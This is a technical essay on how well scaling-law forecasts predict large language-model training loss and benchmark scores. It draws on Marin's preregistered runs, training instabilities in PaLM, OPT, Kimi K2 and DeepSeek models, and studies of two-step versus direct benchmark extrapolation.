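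The optimizer, AdamH, removes the need to set weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training. According to the reading note *Hyperball* (2026), weight decay acts indirectly, by determining the size at which each parameter matrix settles, which in turn determines how far the matrix can turn in one step. AdamH instead holds the projection matrices, which make up most of the model, at their initial size. Weight decay then has almost no effect, and *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* proves that its first-order effect is zero. A forecaster using AdamH therefore doesn't need to work out how weight decay should change with scale, a step that may have gone wrong in some of the comparisons between Muon and AdamW.

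Marin had learned the value of a recipe from an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team "yolo'd the hypers" for that model, launching the run without carefully tuning the hyperparameters, and then had to repair it midway because of loss spikes.

#### How good is 0.2%?

Marin's error of 0.2% is smaller than the 0.5% to 0.7% errors of the best forecasts by other open developers, and Marin published its forecast before training. If Delphi's loss and curve resemble those of the models discussed below, changing the compute by roughly 3% to 10% would shift the loss by the same amount. The error is also smaller than the 0.35% by which Cerebras-GPT runs varied when only the random seed changed. Unless Delphi runs vary much less than that, some of the accuracy was luck, and a second forecast by the same method could easily miss by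 twice as much.

Marin also trained models at 10²¹ and 10²² operations and held them out of the fit. These budgets are about 3 and 33 times the largest fitted budget, so the results can reveal that the curve is becoming inaccurate before the run at 10²³ starts. At the larger budgets, Marin trained several copies with different random seeds, which helps distinguish an error in the curve from random variation between runs. If the copies differ from each other by as much as they differ from the forecast, the miss is only weak evidence that the curve is wrong.

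The held-out runs also test the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The 10²² FLOP model has 9.7 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, according to the demonstration page *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*. The target run used ten times the compute, with about 2.6 times the parameters and 3.9 times the data. The Chinchilla rule would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Since loss changes little near the best model size, the forecast could be accurate even if Marin's split was slightly wrong.

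A later analysis, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, forecasts the same models' loss on mathematical text after a further stage of training. It fits a curve with a loss floor to the runs with budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ and checks it on the runs at 10²¹ and 10²². Readers can remove the largest of the small runs from the fit, which makes the predictions worse. They can also remove the floor, which again makes the forecast too low at very large compute.

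#### Benchmark forecasts

Marin also used Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score close to chance on these tests, and the whole fitted range lies below that, so Marin couldn't just extend a curve of accuracy. It first forecast a soft metric, which was the probability the model gave to each option for multiple-choice questions, and the loss per byte of text for tasks with written answers. It then converted the soft metric into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi family.

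These forecasts are less well supported than the loss forecast. The second curve assumes that a Delphi model gets as many answers right as another developer's model with the same soft metric, although the two had different training data. Errors in the first step also grow in the steep middle of the S-shaped curve, where a small change in probability can change accuracy by many points. A loss forecast within 0.2% therefore doesn't guarantee a similarly accurate benchmark forecast.

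### The 129-billion-parameter run

In spring 2026, Marin launched a training run for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them used for each token. The run covered 1 trillion tokens and took about 10²³ operations, as many as the largest Delphi model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. The final loss was lower, by less than 1% according to Hall, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25.

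The table converts the largest possible miss, a full 1%, into compute, using plausible floors and exponents from other model families.

| Floor | Exponent 0.178 | Exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 times the compute | 1.4 times the compute |
| 1.8 | 1.3 times the compute | 1.7 times the compute |

In the bottom right case, the model did as well as the forecast curve predicts for a run with 1.7 times as much compute. The true multiple is probably lower, since "within 1%" is only an upper limit on the forecast error.

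Marin announced the lower loss as a success, which it was for the model, but the forecast was still wrong by as much as if the loss had come out equally far above 2.252. A developer who relies on a pessimistic forecast may reject a good design or buy more compute than necessary. An unexpectedly low loss can also be a sign of a problem, such as test text leaking into the training data.

Counting only losses above the forecast as misses would also reward setting forecasts too high. If Marin had preregistered a loss of 2.30, the run would have beaten the forecast by a wider margin, but the forecast would have been worse. If developers ever adopt the limits on loss that Pachocki proposed, a loss below the forecast would be the dangerous kind of miss. With a limit of 2.24, a forecast of 2.252 would have suggested that the run was safe to start, but its loss might still have fallen below the limit.

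The error was too small to change the most important decision, which was whether to use a mixture of experts. Hall reports a speedup over the dense Delphi recipe of 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times on the chips Marin used, so even a forecast error equivalent to a factor of 1.7 would not have reversed that choice.

#### Three runs within 1%

Marin trained a second mixture of experts, Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. Dial (2026) writes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that both this run and the 129-billion-parameter run finished within 1% of their loss targets and had no loss spikes. Counting Delphi, three large Marin runs in a row have come close to their forecast loss.

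Luck probably doesn't explain why all three forecasts were so close. If Marin's forecast errors had a standard deviation of 2%, as in the previous section's example, each forecast would have a 38% chance of landing within 1%, and all three would do so about 6% of the time. The runs also differed widely in their training data relative to model size. Delphi's largest model had about 25 training tokens per parameter, while the two mixtures had about 60 and 5,000 per active parameter. But all three runs used about 10²³ operations, so they give no evidence about larger runs.

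Preregistration still leaves room for selection, because Marin chooses which designs to train at scale, and predictability is one of its criteria. Dial lists stable and predictable training among the goals of the next run, and argues that a preregistered forecast is meaningful only if the team has tuned it carefully and trusts the design to scale. A design far from the previous two would have lacked their evidence of stability, so it would have needed a larger advantage to be worth using. This caution is sensible for a small team with one chance at a large run. But it means that Marin's forecasts have been tested on cautious designs, and a developer trying something more unusual should expect larger errors.

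### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion per token and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 25 times that of the largest Delphi run, by the approximation C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The run started in August 2026. Marin planned to finish on 1 December but completed pretraining on 5 November.

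Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced on 2 September that the project had publicly predicted the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources. The prediction, posted in a comment on the project's GitHub tracker, is based on runs 300 times smaller. If that refers to compute, the largest of those runs took about 8 × 10²¹ operations, and the extrapolation factor is about the same as Delphi's. However, the target is much larger than Delphi's and the architecture is harder to train.

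Marin had to extrapolate the learning rate as well as the loss. For the main part of the optimizer that handles the smaller sets of parameters, the fitted rule is

learning rate = 0.0876 · T^(−0.346) · W^(−0.345) · √B

where T is the number of training tokens, W is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens per batch. The rate for most of the matrices is 13/3 times as high. Doubling the training length or the width lowers the learning rate by about 21%, and doubling the batch raises it by 41%. For this run, with a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens, the formula gives about 0.00076. There was no second run of this size to show whether another value would have been better, so a poor fit here would look like a miss in the loss forecast.

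A forecast can also fail if something breaks during the run. In the month before launch, Dial's team looked for faults by running as many experiments as it could on the new hardware. In about one run in ten, one calculation went wrong about once every 10,000 steps. A short test could easily have missed this, but the full run took about 390,000 steps. The team also found that its treatment of the embedding parameters worked at the chosen learning rate but produced growing spikes in the gradients at only 1.2 times that rate. It fixed both problems before launch.

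By early September, Hall said the run was behaving "almost boringly well" and in line with the predictions. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the forecast will hold, because the learning rate falls throughout training and a forecast of the final loss can only be checked at the end.

#### Changes during the run

This forecast is harder to score than Delphi's because Marin changed the run while it was under way. Dial's plot of the training loss marks five changes: a new way of sending tokens to experts, two changes to the data mix, and two increases in the length of the passages.

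The first change concerns tokens that the model failed to process fully. The experts sit on different GPUs, and some receive more tokens than others. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains that the run used a method with a fixed capacity for each expert, which dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments. Each token goes to 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, so if the drops were spread evenly, about a quarter of tokens would lose at least one expert in each layer. Marin later switched to a method that can send uneven numbers of tokens to different GPUs. If this reduced the drops, it probably made the model slightly better than the one Marin launched. Whether it brought the run closer to the forecast depends on how many assignments the small runs had dropped.

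Changing the data mix changes the training loss immediately, whether or not the model gets better. Adding code, for example, lowers it. Dial points out that Snowball's loss can't be compared with that of the 129-billion-parameter model because Snowball trained on more code. Scoring the forecast on Paloma avoids this problem because the test text stays the same, but the new mix can still change what the model learns. If Marin replaced ordinary web text with code and scientific papers, the model could become more useful while improving less on the kinds of text in Paloma.

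The training passages grew from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. As with GPT-3, longer passages make the average token easier to predict, so the training loss falls even if the model has learned nothing new. Marin kept the number of tokens per step constant, so a change in batch size didn't also affect the loss. If Marin tests the final model on longer Paloma passages than it used for the small runs, the score will look better for a reason the scaling law didn't cover.

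Open Athena called the forecast a "lower bound on performance" because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. This makes the forecast easier to satisfy than Delphi's. A result worse than the forecast would count as a failure, but a better one could mean the changes helped, the law was too pessimistic, or both. The bound isn't guaranteed, because a new data mix can make Paloma scores worse.

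Marin could separate these explanations by training a smaller model twice, with and without the changes, and adjusting the forecast by the difference. It could also publish a revised forecast before each change. Because the logs are public, outsiders can make a partial check by comparing the large run's loss just before the first change with the small runs' losses at the same fraction of training. Until that change, the large run was following the recipe behind the forecast. This check covers only the early part of the run, when the learning rate was still high and much of the final drop in loss was yet to come.

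## Training instabilities that small runs did not show

A loss forecast assumes that the large run will train as smoothly as the small ones did, but large runs sometimes break down. The loss may spike, jumping suddenly and then recovering or settling at a worse level, or it may diverge, climbing and staying high. Developers fit their curves to small runs that finished normally, so the curves can't be used to estimate the chance of a breakdown.

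### Three troubled runs

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's team recovered from a spike by returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch of data that had triggered the spike.

Text skipped in this way can be harmless at another point in training, so the fix's success doesn't show that the text was faulty. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the team that built the Ling models, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. When the team detected a spike, it skipped the update and put the same data back into later batches, which improved the training loss. The paper also distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and can push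 benchmark scores close to chance.

Meta's OPT-175B, a model of the same size as GPT-3, had more serious trouble. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss diverged repeatedly, and that the team recovered by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit, by lowering that limit from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

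OPT-175B's learning rate may have contributed to its instability. In the OPT family, the peak learning rate generally falls as the models grow, from 0.0006 at 125 million parameters to 0.00008 at 66 billion. But the 175-billion-parameter model had a peak of 0.00012, the same as the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The team did find one source of instability at a smaller scale, leaving out parts of the Pile partly because they tended to cause gradient spikes at 1.3 billion parameters.

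Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model by scaling up the recipe of an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained without trouble. The larger model had many more loss spikes, but it recovered quickly from each, and for about 70,000 steps the team considered them tolerable. The team cut the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, then limited unusually large updates, and later skipped the worst ones. These measures made the spikes less severe but didn't stop them. Around step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level.

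Rebuilding the optimizer's stored state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to Muon also failed. The team then added query-key normalization, a change to the attention layers explained in the next part. The spikes disappeared when training continued from the existing weights.

Marin had also run smooth trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the breakdown. Those trials were presumably much shorter than the main run, so they couldn't reveal a problem that takes 70,000 steps to develop. The team acknowledged that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without query-key normalization. Better hyperparameters might therefore have prevented the breakdown.

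### How training breaks down

#### Attention scores that grow too large

A transformer's attention layers let each token draw on information from other tokens. For each token i, the layer computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and for each token j it computes another list called a key, kⱼ. The attention score between them is

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the lists. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^z.

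As the scores grow, the weights become more extreme. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. If both scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the first weight exceeds 99.99% and the other token has almost no effect on the layer's output. Small changes to the scores then barely alter the weights, so training can hardly correct the problem.

Queries and keys both depend on trained parameters, so doubling those parameters quadruples the attention scores. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) suggests that this is why these scores are the first numbers in the model to grow out of control.

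*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes an instability that Google's researchers encountered while developing ViT-22B, an image model. The largest earlier dense model of its type had 4 billion parameters. At around 8 billion, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps, with attention weights close to 0 or 1. The researchers fixed this with query-key normalization (QK-norm), which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the layer multiplies them.

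A normalized score computed from lists of 128 numbers can't exceed √128, or about 11, unless the model learns to multiply the normalized values by more than 1. Dial fixed this multiplier at 1.3 in Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, so training can't raise it.

#### Output scores that drift

In its last layer, a language model gives every possible next token a score, y. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

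pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^y over all tokens

Adding the same number to every output score (logit) leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't penalize a shift in all the scores together. Wortsman and colleagues saw the scores become very negative towards the end of training in a model with only 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1.

The remedy is z-loss, which Google used for PaLM. It adds a small penalty, 0.0001 × (log Z)², that keeps Z close to 1. Weight decay also helped in the larger models that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

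Removing one cause of this drift can leave another in place. The optimizer for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model holds the final matrix at a constant size, which should limit the output scores. But without z-loss, the loss still blew up in runs that used a lot of data for their model size. Dial traced this to a separate multiplier, applied just before the matrix, that kept growing.

#### Updates that become too small

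AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, v, and of the squared gradient, u. It changes the parameter in proportion to

v / (√u + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero and normally makes no difference. But if the gradient is steady and only as large as ε, the update shrinks to half its normal size, and if the gradient is a tenth of ε, the update shrinks to 9%.

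Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models grow and as learning rates rise. The activations entering the final normalization layer get larger, and that layer scales the gradients down by the same factor. In their largest model (4.8 billion parameters), gradients fell to around 10⁻⁸ at a learning rate of 0.3. Lowering AdamW's ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge.

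A developer could easily miss this failure because the loss may not jump. Part of the model learns too slowly, and the final loss ends up higher than predicted.

#### Numbers that do not fit the format

Zhang and colleagues at Meta stored OPT-175B's weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that saves time and memory but can't hold numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero. To keep small gradients from being rounded to zero, the training software multiplied the loss by a large factor and reduced that factor whenever a result overflowed. When the loss diverged, the factor tended to crash to zero while the outputs of the final layer grew sharply. The team therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank.

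FP8, an 8-bit format, is more restrictive, and the version the Ling team used can't hold numbers above 448. Many recent models contain SwiGLU, a function that multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. *PowLU* (2026) points out that SwiGLU's output can grow with the square of its input. An input of 20 would then give 400, but an input of 22 would give 484, which is too large for this format.

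Developers can scale numbers down before converting them, but a single very large value then squeezes all the others into a few coarse steps near zero. The Ling team reduces this loss of precision by scaling small blocks of numbers separately. *PowLU* instead proposes a replacement for SwiGLU that grows more slowly, and reports competitive results in models with 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters.

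Rounding can also cause problems without overflow. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* repeats an unconfirmed story that GPT-4's training went badly at first because OpenAI's chips added up numbers in FP16. Above 2,048, this format can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A running total of 10,000 ones would therefore stop at 2,048, about a fifth of the correct sum. A small run on a few chips might never add up enough numbers to reveal the bug.

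### Reproducing the failures in small models

Large training runs are too expensive to destabilize on purpose. Wortsman and colleagues found that raising the learning rate in small models was enough to reproduce the instabilities seen in large ones.

They trained models of several sizes at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. By default, each run lasted 100,000 steps and used about 13 billion tokens. They summarised the results for each size by learning-rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the loss at the best learning rate. If a run diverged, they capped its loss at the value before training so that it couldn't dominate the average.

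Without QK-norm, the highest learning rate at which a model could train fell as models grew, so a small model at a high learning rate fails in the same way as a larger model at a lower one. The remedies that worked for small models also worked for larger ones. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

Even with QK-norm, sensitivity to the learning rate rose as models grew, and it rose faster with extra layers than with extra width. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training helped, especially in the larger models.

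Wortsman and colleagues also tested µP, the method that Cerebras used to carry settings from small models to large ones. µP kept the best learning rate constant as models became wider, but it did not make training less sensitive to the learning rate or remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates. A developer can therefore transfer the learning rate correctly and still have training fail at a slightly higher one.

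#### Predicting a breakdown

Wortsman and colleagues then predicted that a model would fail before they trained it.

1. They recorded the largest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 steps, for each model size and learning rate.
2. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to show how this score changed with model size.
3. They noticed that every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged.
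4. They extended the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 to the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters, where it passed 10,000.
5. They trained that model without QK-norm. It diverged, and its largest attention score was close to the predicted value.

This forecast of a breakdown worked because attention scores follow a trend across model sizes that still train normally. However, the evidence is a single run, one step up in model size, at a learning rate about 14 times the peak rate of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model.

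The size at which attention scores become harmful may differ between models. Wortsman and colleagues forced the scores to chosen sizes in a 10-million-parameter model. The loss got worse at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention layers. Yet *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. The high scores come from fewer than 30 attention heads, the units within a layer that compute attention separately. These heads put most of their weight on one token by default. Rapid growth in the scores is probably a better warning sign than any fixed limit.

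Marin used a similar method to find the problem with the embedding parameters of its 535-billion-parameter model. Dial raised their learning rate in a small model trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/280,000 of the full run's compute. The largest spike in the embedding gradient was about 6 times the median at the planned rate, about 60 times at a rate 20% higher, and about 700 times at a rate 40% higher. The team solved the problem by switching the embeddings to a different optimizer.

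#### Fast spikes

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, whereas many spikes in large runs appear within a few steps. One cause is that AdamW's running average of squared gradients is out of date, which makes the next updates too large. In *COPUS*, this happened when the batch size increased during training. The learning rate rose immediately, but the average reflected the earlier gradients for a few more steps.

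Small models also have fast spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) examines one in a model with 162 million parameters, where the worst single prediction had a loss of 610 nats because the model gave an extremely high score to an unrelated word fragment. Replacing the last token of the preceding text with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats. When an error depends this heavily on one token, small runs can show that spikes happen, but they can't be used to predict when a larger run will have one.

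### Failures that needed more tokens or a larger model

A typical run by Wortsman and colleagues used 13 billion tokens, which is also too few to reveal problems that build up slowly. Halving or doubling the number of steps made little difference to learning-rate sensitivity, but FP8 training can fail after running for much longer than that.

In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained models in FP8 on up to 2 trillion tokens. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) reports that Fishman and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models began to diverge after 200 billion tokens. Earlier tests used at most about 100 billion tokens, so they were too short to show the problem.

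Fishman and colleagues traced the instability in FP8 training to SwiGLU, which multiplies two numbers, each produced by its own set of weights. Over a long run, the two sets of weights become aligned, so both numbers grow large together and their product can be very large. They introduced a modified version, Smooth-SwiGLU, to fix this. *To FP8 and Back Again* questions whether the fix makes FP8 equivalent to 16-bit training or only keeps it stable long enough for the experiments.

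*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports that switching the 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens made training 26% faster. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01, then seemed stable for 300 billion tokens. After that it rose much more, which a trial of 200 billion tokens would not have shown, and the team went back to the earlier checkpoint and format.

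#### Kimi K2

Before training Kimi K2, Moonshot AI used Muon to train a pilot model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them used for each token. The model's largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that scores this high usually lead to instability, including spikes and occasional divergence, and that such growth occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW.

Moonshot AI couldn't use QK-norm in Kimi K2 because the model's memory-saving attention design never computes the full keys when the finished model is running. Instead, the company invented QK-Clip, which checks the largest attention score, S, in each head after every update. If S is above 100, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100/S). For a score of 400, this halves both matrices and brings the score down to 100.

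In Kimi K2 itself, the scores soon reached the limit of 100, then began to fall without further adjustment after about 30% of training. The run finished without a spike. The pilot that exposed the problem used over a quarter as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, so the problem might not have appeared in a much smaller pilot.

QK-Clip doesn't prevent every failure with Muon. In *Musec* (2026), a small model diverged at a very high learning rate with both ordinary Muon and Moonshot AI's version. Limiting the size of Muon's running average of gradients let the model finish training.

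#### Hyper-connections

DeepSeek's problem came from the connections between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so the original signal can pass through the whole model unchanged. Hyper-connections, which other researchers introduced in 2024, replace this single path with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them at every layer.

The effects of mixing multiply from layer to layer, so a design that seems harmless in a shallow model can fail in a deep one. If each mix made the signal 10% stronger, 20 mixes would make it about 7 times as strong, and 80 would make it about 2,000 times as strong.

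In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested hyper-connections with four paths in a 27-billion-parameter model. The loss surged unexpectedly at around step 12,000, and the combined mixing amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000. The learned mixing made the design unstable, but in preliminary tests it had provided 0.022 of the design's total loss improvement of 0.027.

"mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections" keeps the mixing but requires the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Each output is a weighted average of the inputs, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so extra layers don't make the signal grow. In practice the software only approximates these matrices, and the largest amplification was about 1.6. Training was 6.7% slower than with ordinary connections.

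DeepSeek adopted this version for its next models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the original hyper-connections often became numerically unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers.

### Effects on the loss forecast

Some of these failures barely affected the final loss, while others left the model permanently worse than it should have been or ended the run. The table gives the outcome for each.

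| Run | Effect on loss | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | Recovered after each spike | About 2,000 steps repeated in total |
| Marin 32B | Temporary increase after adding QK-norm | 6.5–10 billion tokens to catch up |
| Apertus 8B, FP8 trial | None after going back | Up to 300 billion tokens of training discarded |
| DeepSeek 27B, hyper-connections | Surge, but the run finished | None reported |
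| Ling-1T, FP8 | Average offset of about 0.1% | None |
| OPT-175B | Probably a lasting offset of unknown size | Repeated restarts |
| Wortsman and colleagues' 4.8B model, learning rate 0.01 | Diverged | Run lost |

A repaired run can still finish close to its forecast if the developer acts early. Marin's catch-up period took less than 0.2% of the run's 6.4 trillion tokens, and the loss then settled slightly below its earlier trend. Despite the surge, DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections beat the ordinary version on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report. The restricted version did better still on seven.

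OPT-175B is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues changed the learning rate several times during the run, which visibly affected the loss on held-out text. Its final loss therefore reflects a different training recipe from the one used for the smaller OPT models. This may explain some of the large errors in forecasts of OPT-175B in the survey of many model families, but the survey didn't test this.

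A small, lasting offset in loss is hard to detect by comparing a run with its forecast. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that training Ling-1T in FP8 for 900 billion tokens kept the loss within 0.25% of the 16-bit baseline, with an average difference of about 0.1%. Under the floors and exponents used earlier for Marin's 129-billion-parameter run, 0.1% is equivalent to about 2% to 5% of the compute. FP8 improved hardware utilization by about 15%, so the trade was probably worthwhile. But the average offset is only half the error of Marin's Delphi forecast, the most accurate advance forecast described so far. The Ling team could measure so small an offset only because it had a 16-bit run for comparison.

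## Forecasts of benchmark scores

A training run can match its loss forecast exactly and still produce unexpected scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and problems used to compare models. GPT-3's loss followed a smooth trend, but its arithmetic scores jumped. To forecast a score, developers usually first predict an intermediate quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy.

### From compute to accuracy in two steps

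Accuracy is a hard metric, because each answer counts as either right or wrong. A soft metric, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer, can show progress while the answers are still wrong. The two-step method fits one curve to each link in the chain:

1. From small runs, fit a curve of the soft metric against compute, and extend it to the planned run.
2. From any models with known scores, fit an S-shaped curve of accuracy against the soft metric, and use it to convert the first result into a score.

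For a test with four options per question, the second curve could be

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the soft metric after shifting and rescaling. Accuracy starts at 25%, the score for guessing, rises steeply in the middle and levels off at 100%. The effect of an error in the first step therefore depends on where the model lands. If s is off by 0.2, accuracy is off by 3.7 points in the middle of the curve, but by only about 0.6 points where accuracy is already 97%.

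Meta used this method in 2024 for Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the result for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Meta fitted the first curve only to the small runs it had also used to choose the model's size, so the extrapolation factor was about 3,800.

For the second curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the target's compute, so this step required much less extrapolation than the first. But the Llama 2 models had a different data mix and tokenizer, so Meta had to assume that two models with the same score on the soft metric would get the same number of answers right. Marin made the same assumption in its benchmark forecasts for Delphi.

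Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but doesn't give the size of the error. The score was also fairly easy to forecast, because large models were by then close to the maximum on ARC Challenge. The chat versions of Llama 3 scored 83.4% with 8 billion parameters, 94.8% with 70 billion and 96.9% with 405 billion. The forecast was for the base model, so these scores can't be compared with it directly, but they show how little room for improvement was left. Someone who guessed that the 405-billion-parameter chat model would merely equal the 70-billion one would have been off by about 2 points. The result is good evidence that the method can work far beyond the fitted runs, but a benchmark on which the model scored near the middle of the curve would have been a harder test.

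### Model ladders and direct fits

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on more tasks. They trained a ladder of small models and used it to predict the scores of two larger target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the targets. Both targets were trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla ratio, so in the first step the researchers predicted the soft metric from model size and amount of data as separate variables, instead of from compute alone.

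On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, which is more than half the gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models on ARC Challenge. The tasks with large errors were often those where a model's score fluctuated most from one checkpoint to the next. Some of the error therefore comes from noise in the scores, which a better curve wouldn't remove.

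A newer approach skips the soft metric. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The law OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has the same form. This form produces an S-shaped curve without a second step, because Q stays near 0 at low compute and approaches 1 at high compute.

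A law fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations predicted the scores of finished runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a harder programming test than HumanEval, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because the models solved so few of the problems.

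On the same runs, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the second step magnifies the errors of the first. They also write that the two-step curves often fit the small runs better and fail only when extended, but in their results the two-step curves fit the small runs worse on average. Bhagia and colleagues had compared the two approaches on their own models and preferred two steps.

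The disagreement is hard to settle from these studies. The Apple team extrapolated by a factor of less than 10, and the main advantage of the two-step method is that its second curve can be fitted on stronger models when the small runs are weak. The team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were noisy. This is sensible, but it means the direct law can't be fitted when every small model scores near chance.

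The choice of soft metric can matter as much as the number of steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated ARC Challenge accuracy along the training of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 13 points for an exponential curve based on ordinary loss, 7 for an S-shaped curve, and 2 for a proxy meant to replace loss. But on ARC Easy, a set of simpler questions, the exponential curve was almost exact and a similar proxy was off by 5 points. Before a run, a developer would not know which method to trust for a given task.

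### Tasks that leave the trend

Google's 2022 report on PaLM contains some of the best-known cases in which extrapolation failed to predict benchmark scores. Google trained models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and tested them on BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks. On some tasks, the largest model scored far above a straight line drawn through the two smaller models' scores. Two points can't show whether a curve is about to steepen, so a forecaster could not have predicted the jump from those scores.

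On some tasks, larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected 11 such tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, which GPT-4 later solved. In 2023, a team led by Jason Wei at Google tested even larger models on them, including PaLM, and reported in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* that performance fell and then rose again on six of the tasks and kept falling on only four.

Wei's team suggested that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. In Hindsight Neglect, the easier task is to judge a bet by whether it won, and the real one is to judge it by the odds. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model learns the easier task and so answers the real one wrongly, and a large model learns to ignore the easier task.

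To find out how common such behavior is, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. That study had accurately forecast the average error on 17 tasks, but left forecasts for individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for each task and looked for a trend that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation, such as

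accuracy = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss and a, b and c are fitted. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On the other 28, accuracy fell as models improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

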